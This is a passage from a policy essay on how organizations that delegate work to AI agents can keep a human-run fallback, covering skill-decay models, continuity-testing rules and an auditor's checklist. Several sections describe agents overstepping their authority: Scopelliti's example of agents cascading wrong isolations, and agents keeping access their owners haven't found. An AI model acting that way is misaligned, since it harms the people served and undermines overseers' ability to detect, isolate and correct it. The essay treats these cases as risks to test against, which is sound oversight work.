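Companies left to decide for themselves probably keep too few capable people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can either leave work to AI or keep its workers involved. Involving them lowers output today, because the AI does the work better, but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. The firm gets only part of the benefit, since workers can take the skill to another employer. In the model, this makes the firm invest less in skill when workers respond only weakly to the chance to build it, though competition for ambitious workers can have the opposite effect.

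Shelby describes how this could happen at a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions and whose contact center could take over if the assistant failed. As long as the assistant works, managers will be tempted to cut the contact center's staff. No single cut would look like a decision to give up the backup, but at some point the center will be too small to take over.

The firm's calculation also leaves out the wider loss of control that concerns Sienicki and Sienicki. A single insurer has little reason to spend money preventing that loss.

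Those are arguments for a legal duty, but the same research suggests that the duty could be expensive. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization whose staff and an automated checker both look for errors. While the checker works, the organization finds 99.3 percent of errors with the best checker and 86.8 percent with the weakest. But the organization with the best checker stops routine practice, and when that checker first fails, the staff find only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent when the weakest checker first fails.

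Gan and Gan then require the organization to keep enough skill to find at least half of the errors during any interruption. This adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organization would have kept that much skill anyway, but it raises costs by about 15 percent with the best one. These results come from a model rather than measurements, but they suggest that a legal minimum would become more expensive as AI improved.

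*Three Ceilings* (2026), a study of markets for expert services, reaches a more discouraging result. In its model, people have to review at least this share of the work to keep their skill from fading:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades through disuse, φ is how much people learn from AI failures, and π is how often the AI fails. Suppose γ is 0.02 and φ is 1. If the AI fails in 10 percent of cases, people have to review 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or 17 percent, of the work. If it fails in 1 percent of cases, they have to review 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or 67 percent. People have to review more of a better AI's work because the model assumes that they learn only from failures, which are rarer when the AI is better.

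An office doesn't have to accept that assumption. It can give people old cases to decide, or invented ones with known errors. Gan and Gan think such exercises might replace routine work as practice, but somebody would have to measure whether they do.

Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan cite the US rule that a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every three months to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. If each of the benefits office's 20 hardship caseworkers practiced for 56 hours a quarter, the equivalent of the reactor operator's seven shifts, the total would be 1,120 hours. That is about two full-time jobs, or 5 percent of the 40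 people's time, which seems reasonable because the whole core depends on the hardship desk.

The duty would be harder to meet where people are too slow to do the work, as with checking a million card payments a day. The bank could not obey a law that required *human* service there, but if the law only required service *without AI agents*, the bank could use fixed rules, such as approving small payments and refusing large ones.

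### Who should set the minimum

Reasonable minimums can differ, as the rules for drinking water show. When the piped supply fails in England and Wales, companies must provide at least 10 liters per person per day within the first 24 hours, according to *Planned interruptions*, guidance from the economic regulator Ofwat. South Africa also uses 10 liters, but its rule applies to interruptions of more than 24 hours and includes sanitation, according to acts.co.za's *Water Services Act, 1997* (1997).

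Other sources give lower and higher figures. The UK government's advice to households, *Water supply interruptions or outages*, gives 2.5 to 3 liters a day for drinking. The government's evidence review, *Minimum water requirements*, found that experts on disasters and refugee camps disagreed but generally put the need at 15 to 20 liters. The review rated most of the evidence as very low quality. Anglian Water's *Alternative water supplies* promises 10 liters at first and 20 if the problem lasts more than 120 hours.

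For a town of 100,000 people, 3 liters per person means delivering 300 metric tons of water a day, and 20 liters means 2,000. A company that chose its own minimum could defend the lower figure on the grounds that nobody would die of thirst, but residents who had to cook, wash and flush toilets for a week would choose a higher one. Anglian Water's two levels are sensible because people can put up with very little water for a day or two but not for long.

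UK banks have to satisfy two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority focuses on the bank's soundness and the stability of the financial system, while the FCA focuses on harm to consumers and the integrity of markets. Suppose a small bank could survive five days without making payments, but its customers would be in serious trouble after one. The limit might then be five days for the Prudential Regulation Authority and one day for the FCA. The bank may concentrate on the stricter limit if it can show that doing so also meets the Prudential Regulation Authority's aims.

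The benefits office would face the same kind of disagreement. The next table shows three minimums that different groups might choose.

| Who chooses | What the core includes | People needed | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's managers | The 38-person core | 38 | 105% |
| A regulator | The same, plus appeals at 20 percent and four people checking payments for errors | 50 | 80% |
| Claimants | The managers' core, plus appeals at 20 percent and urgent new claims | 97 | 41% |

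None of these is obviously wrong. The regulator would worry about public money and legal rights, while claimants would care more about getting a decision before their savings ran out. People who haven't applied yet would lose the most if new claims stopped, but they are the least likely to be consulted.

Labor law has dealt with a similar question for decades, because some countries require a minimum service during strikes. In the International Labour Office's *Freedom of Association and Collective Bargaining* (1994), a committee of legal experts recommended limiting this service to what is strictly necessary to meet people's basic needs. The committee said workers' organizations should be able to help define the service with employers and public authorities, preferably when no dispute is under way, and that a joint or independent body could quickly settle disagreements. It also noted that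 a service such as household garbage collection can become essential if a strike lasts long enough.

Britain tried a more direct approach with the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023, which let employers order staff to work during a strike so that services met a level set by ministers. By August 2024 no employer had issued such an order, according to *Government to repeal ‘pointless’ anti-strike law in industrial relations ‘reset’* (2024). The UK government's *Update on minimum service levels* (2024) reported that many employers thought the law unworkable. Parliament repealed it in 2025. The government that published the update opposed the law, and employers had reasons to avoid conflict with their unions that would not apply to AI agents. Still, the episode suggests that a minimum has little effect if the organizations that must deliver it don't support it.

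For the benefits office, the ministry should probably set the results and leave the methods to the managers. It could require that nobody without money for food waits more than a day, and that no urgent claim waits more than 14 days. While the agents were still working, it would first ask claimants' groups what they could bear and the 40 employees what they could do. If it chose the claimants' version, the office would have to find 57 more people or a much quicker way of deciding urgent claims.

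## Testing whether the human-run core is real

The benefits office's 38-person core depends on caseworkers deciding each hardship request in nine minutes, a speed nobody has measured. The office can find out whether they are that fast only by having them do the work with the agents off.

### What FEMA and ISO require

FEMA tells agencies to exercise each PMEF every year and each MEF every two years. Agencies must also show once a year that their leaders can keep command of the organization. When it exercises a function, the agency confirms that the people named in the plan have the authority, training and equipment to do the work and can access the records. The mission owner and the agency's senior continuity official then approve a report on the findings and make it available to FEMA.

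Agencies run smaller tests more often. They test their call lists every month, their communications systems every quarter and the recovery of essential records every year. Staff who would take over in a devolution must check once a year, from the site they would use, that everything they need works. FEMA's evaluators ask for the records of all these tests every two years.

These rules give an AI-run organization two easy ways to avoid a real test. The agency chooses which of its continuity arrangements to exercise, so it could probably comply by moving its AI agents to a second data center, without anyone deciding a case by hand. The mission owner also approves the report on the function he or she runs.

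Clause 8.5 of ISO 22301 requires organizations to run a program of exercises that, over time, confirms that their continuity arrangements work. They must plan realistic scenarios with clear aims, write a formal report after each exercise and act on what they learn. They must hold exercises at planned intervals, though the standard sets no fixed frequency, and whenever something significant changes. In an AI-run organization, a new model or a doubled caseload should count as a significant change, and either could happen several times a year.

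### From a discussion to a full run

Tests differ mainly in how much of the real work people do.

| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Planners read the plan and look for gaps | Outdated names, missing steps | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Tabletop exercise | People play their own roles and talk through a scenario | Confusion about who decides | Speed, skill and access to systems |
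| Component test | Staff try one part, such as restoring a backup | Whether that part works | Whether the parts work together |
| Partial run | People perform one function without the agents | Time per case and errors | Competition for the same staff |
| Full run | People perform the whole core without the agents | Whether 40 people are enough | Problems that take weeks to appear |

A tabletop exercise is cheap, and it could reveal that only the senior official may approve a payment. But it doesn't show whether a caseworker who says "I would check the applicant's identity" can open the file.

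Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose a full run for AI agents that help operate power grids. The operator would periodically withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty could take over in the time the agent normally has. They would require this "unplug-the-agent drill" at the two highest of their six levels of autonomy, because people's skill fades while the agent works well and the agent's performance figures would not show the loss. The few existing agents of this kind run on simulators, so there are no drill results from a working grid.

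If a full run failed at the benefits office, claimants could go without food. The office might begin by giving people 100 of the 1,000 daily hardship requests, which two caseworkers could decide, and letting the agents take back any request that has waited half a day. That would show how fast the caseworkers work, but not whether 20 of them can work at once with only eight people looking after records and systems.

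Outages also provide unscheduled tests. In the overlapping failures of September 3, 2026, Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, called the failures a wake-up call for enterprises. Three hours is long enough to learn whether staff can log in and pay someone without the agents. An organization that recorded what its staff managed to do that morning has better evidence than most exercises would give it.

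### How often organizations test their plans

Most organizations appear to hold some kind of exercise. BCI's *Your Emergency Plans Will be Activated* cites research in which over 80 percent of organizations trained staff at least once a year and a similar share exercised their plans.

Far fewer run their real work on the backup arrangements. In Forrester and the Disaster Recovery Journal's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026), 40 percent of respondents said they ran some or all of their systems from an alternate data center at least once a year. Another 27 percent did not and had no plans to. Only 33 people answered that question, so the true share could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Many were readers of the journal or clients of Forrester, who probably test more than most. Forrester found that many organizations test one component at a time, although a real failure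 may take out a whole data center.

Confidence in a recovery plan is a poor substitute for testing it. *When Business Continuity Fails* (2026), from RIMS, a society for risk managers, reports a survey of more than 500 senior leaders. Of these, 92 percent were confident of meeting their recovery objectives, but only 39 percent had met their recovery time in their most significant disruption. Their usual record is probably better, because the worst disruption is the one most likely to defeat a plan. RIMS also says that 75 percent missed their targets entirely, which is hard to reconcile with the 39 percent.

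In July 2026 the inspector general of Florida's health department reviewed its continuity plan, which the department's head and the state's emergency managers had approved in 2025. According to the Florida Department of Health's *The Department's Disaster Recovery Plan* (2026), the department had not run the required annual tests of the plan, or of three of its four mission-critical computer systems, in the previous two years. The inspector general still called the plan "robust." The department agreed to test the three systems by mid-December 2026 and expects wider exercises to begin in spring 2027.

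Washington, D.C., appears to have made more progress. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Continuity of Operations (COOP) Planning Evaluation* (2024) found that 46 city agencies exercised their plans in 2022, compared with two in 2015. Those 46 were 58 percent of the 79 agencies that the city's emergency management agency tracked. But the city may have as many as 130 agencies, and nobody had settled which ones the law covered. If it covered all 130, the share would be 35 percent.

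The emergency managers also let agencies count their response to COVID-19 as an exercise. This was reasonable, since few exercises are as demanding as a pandemic, but working from home did not teach agencies to work without computers. The managers accepted plans they knew lacked essential items and did not check whether agencies had fixed the weaknesses their exercises revealed. They even treated the water utility as compliant although it would not show them its plan.

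The inspector general made 11 recommendations, and the emergency managers agreed to all of them. A follow-up inspection began in April 2025 and stopped that September to give them more time. *Re-Engagement of Follow-Up Inspection to the District’s Continuity of Operations Planning Evaluation* (Wilcoxson, 2026) announced in July 2026 that the inspection would resume. Two and a half years after the report, the inspector general was still asking for a complete list of the agencies that must comply.

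Organizations also tend to test what is easy to test. A Business Wire release about a survey of agentic AI failures cites data from Keepit, which sells backup services. Keepit found that organizations tested restoring identity systems, which control who may log in and do what, only a quarter as often as restoring office software. Keepit has a commercial interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, it matters a great deal for a human-run core, because caseworkers cannot use their skills if the identity system does not authorize them to make payments.

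### When a fallback counts

Shelby argues that human oversight is a real backup only if the people are there, can still do the work without the AI, and practice often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has shut down the manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional." The firm must then treat the AI as irreducible, whatever it has written in its register.

That judgment decides which of Shelby's four tiers an AI component belongs to. The last column applies them to the benefits office.

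| Tier | How much the service depends on the AI | Ways to manage without it | What the firm should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavily | None | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback | Hardship decisions, if nobody can make them by hand |
| 2 | Heavily | Another AI, or a reduced service | Set limits for running without the AI and rehearse the change | Hardship decisions, if 20 caseworkers can make them |
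| 3 | Little | None | Watch for growing dependence | Long-range forecasts of claims |
| 4 | Little | Another AI | Ordinary monitoring | The staff newsletter |

The same function can be in Tier 1 or Tier 2 depending on whether 20 people can do a job they may not have done for a year, so an office could slip from Tier 2 to Tier 1 without changing any of its software.

Lower-tier components can also add up to a serious risk. In one of Shelby's examples, a single supplier's model answers customers, runs several internal tools and reads new clients' documents. Each use may not be critical on its own, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the supplier failed. Shelby therefore has firms assess each supplier as well as each component.

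Anyone using the tiers to judge a human-run core should count only fallbacks that work without AI agents. Shelby puts an important component in Tier 2 if the firm can replace it with another supplier's model. That is sensible for keeping a service running, but an office that could change models in an hour might still have no staff who can decide a claim.

Shelby also wants firms to set limits for wrong answers, not just outages, because a model can respond on time and still be wrong. A firm would regularly give the AI cases with known answers and decide beforehand what error rate counts as failure. Shelby concedes that this monitoring is much harder when an outside supplier runs the model and may change it without notice. The tiers are a matter of judgment, and the worked examples are illustrations, so it is unclear whether two assessors would put the same component in the same tier.

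### The Command Continuity Test

In *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, which BCI published in October 2026, Scopelliti asks whether people can regain command of AI that is still running. The article is about agents that respond to emergencies. In its main example, one agent wrongly concludes that attackers have broken into a healthy system and cuts it off. A second agent notices the outage and redirects traffic, and a third takes the redirected traffic as a sign of new trouble, so within seconds the agents' response is adding to the disruption.

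Scopelliti's Command Continuity Test checks whether people have five capabilities. These apply almost unchanged to agents that do ordinary office work. The last column lists possible tests for the benefits office.

| Capability | What people must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognize that the agent is behaving abnormally | Slip wrong decisions into the day's files and time how long it takes someone to report them |
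| Isolation | Separate the agent from its systems, passwords and tools | Cut it off, then have a security tester try its old passwords |
| Authority recovery | Take its permissions back quickly | Time how long a caseworker waits for permission to pay |
| Operational fallback | Continue essential work without it | Run the hardship desk by hand |
| Reconstruction | Find out what it did before they regained control | Have staff list every record it changed in one hour, then check the list against a protected log |

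An organization needs all five. The benefits office might run its hardship desk perfectly by hand and still send money to the wrong accounts, because nobody could tell which bank details the agents had altered.

A drill in which the agents disappear tests the fallback and perhaps the return of authority, but it cannot test detection, because everybody knows the agents have stopped. Scopelliti therefore recommends a harder exercise, in which the AI is available, authorized and wrong. Such an exercise seems necessary, since Perez reports that in four of five documented harms from AI, nothing stopped the system.

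Scopelliti calls the time between an agent overstepping its authority and people noticing the *detection gap*. An organization that notices within five seconds can still respond, but a gap of five hours could be catastrophic. The benefits office's gap would probably be much longer. If 2 percent of the agents' decisions become wrong and people check 50 at random each day, the chance of finding at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent, on the first day and about 95 percent by the third. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong decisions they see, reaching 95 percent takes six days, so fading skill weakens detection as well as the fallback.

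The gap grows even longer when reviewers stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for people spending less time on each review while still approving the same share of the agents' work.

Scopelliti sets no pass marks, so an office that takes a day to recover its permissions could claim the capability as easily as one that takes a minute. Neither Scopelliti nor Shelby reports a trial in a real organization, and there is no evidence yet that organizations that do well on either measure cope better when they lose their AI.

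### A checklist for an outside judge

An auditor, regulator or board member could combine these ideas into five measurements. The judge should come from outside, because managers who design the core and run the drill have an incentive to score it generously.

| Measurement | What the judge calculates | How managers can improve it on paper | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio | People available ÷ people needed | Drop functions, or assume faster work | Recalculate with last year's list and the times from the drill |
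| Functions performed | Share of essential functions that people completed from start to finish in the past year | Shrink the list, or let agents do one awkward step | Follow a case from request to payment |
| Time taken | Hours from the stop order to the first payment, and minutes per case | Announce the drill, or pick easy cases | Choose the date and draw the cases at random |
| Error rate | Wrong payments and wrong refusals, counted separately | Refuse or approve every doubtful case | Include cases with known answers |
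| Age of the last unassisted run | Months since people last ran the core without agents | Count a discussion or a brief outage | Set a minimum length and number of cases |

The most tempting way to game the test is to shrink the list of essential functions, because that improves two measurements at once. The benefits office has four essential functions and its core runs two of them, so it can score at most 50 percent for functions performed. If its managers reclassify new claims and appeals as deferrable, it can score 100 percent. The coverage ratio also rises, even though nobody has learned anything new. GAO's audits found lists that were too long because offices wanted their work labeled essential, but a score that rewards short lists would encourage managers to cut too much. The judge should start from what the office owes the public and ask for a reason whenever a function is removed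 from the list.

A drill with an announced date can exaggerate the office's readiness almost as much. Managers cancel leave, caseworkers reread the manual, and the agents clear the backlog the night before. All 40 people come to work, whereas on an ordinary day absences would leave the core short-staffed. The judge could instead announce that a drill will happen sometime in the next three months and tell only the senior official the date.

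A drill that uses only easy cases underestimates the time per decision. Suppose three-quarters of hardship requests take seven minutes and the rest, which involve missing papers or a disputed identity, take 20. The average is 10.25 minutes, which is too slow for the core, but a drill using only the easy cases would give an average of seven.

Errors need two counts because caseworkers can reduce one kind by making more of the other. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well people tell good cases from bad ones:

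d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that people catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that they wrongly reject. The function z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve. In one of their examples, people catch 50 percent of errors while rejecting 5 percent of good cases. If the same people become more suspicious and reject 20 percent of good cases, they catch 78.9 percent of errors. Their d′ is 1.645 both times, so their skill has not changed. At the hardship desk, the extra people rejected would be ones who had no money for food.

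The judge also has to measure errors with the AI off. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Results from procedures with AI would not have revealed this drop. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of it.

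Even aviation has struggled to keep a record of unassisted runs. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

### Reading a falling score

Suppose the benefits office has these results two years running.

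| Measurement | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage ratio, as planned | 105% | 105% |
| Essential functions performed | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average time per hardship decision | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Error rate | 4% | 7% |
| Age of the last unassisted run | 2 months | 9 months |

The planned coverage ratio hasn't changed, because the office has the same staff and caseload. But at 11 minutes per decision, the hardship desk needs 25 people instead of 20, and the whole core needs 43. The real ratio is 40 ÷ 43, or 93 percent, so people could no longer run the core as designed.

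The rise in errors may be due to chance, depending on how many decisions the judge checked. If the judge checked 100 each year, chance could easily explain a move from four errors to seven. With 1,000 decisions, about one day's requests, the same rise in the error rate would be convincing evidence of decline. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes regular "AI-off" periods and divides the change in people's unaided performance by the time between them. Here, correct decisions fell from 96 to 93 percent in 12 months, or by a quarter of a percentage point a month. The method comes from a simulation, but an office could use it unchanged. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) similarly recommends tracking unaided performance over time instead of checking it only when an organization certifies its staff.

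A lower score can also mean that the test has become more accurate. If the first drill was announced and the second was not, much of the difference may come from the surprise. The judge should therefore use the same method for at least two years, or run both versions once and compare them.

Managers need to act well before a score reaches the minimum, because training takes time. Gan and Gan give the example of an organization that loses 10 percent of its capability each period and where new training takes four periods to help. To avoid a shortfall in the meantime, it must start with 1.372 times the capability it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³). Under the same assumptions, the hardship desk, which needs 20 capable caseworkers, would have to start with 28. An office with 24 would have enough today but fall below 20 before new training could help.

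If managers ignore several years of decline, switching off the agents may not bring back the skill the agents replaced. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this loss "capability debris." *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that there is a threshold beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Where that threshold lies is an open question, and the checklist cannot locate it. The benefits office would probably be near it once nobody there could teach a new caseworker.

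*Policy myopia* also argues that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can make institutions look responsible and so help them justify handing still more over to AI. A yearly drill could have the same effect if managers cited each high score as a reason to cut the staff who achieved it.

The checklist leaves out several things that could make the human-run core fail. A drill with cooperative agents is weak evidence about how agents would behave if they had kept access somewhere their owners haven't looked, so isolation needs its own test. The bank may be running normally on the day of the drill but lose its own AI in a real crisis. A short drill also cannot show whether people would still come to work in the fourth week, or whether the duty officer would order a stop that might turn out to be unnecessary.

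It also measures only a temporary service. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether an organization that has delegated its work to AI could reverse that decision in practice. So a judge should also ask how many people the benefits office could hire and train in the month or so that its core lasts.
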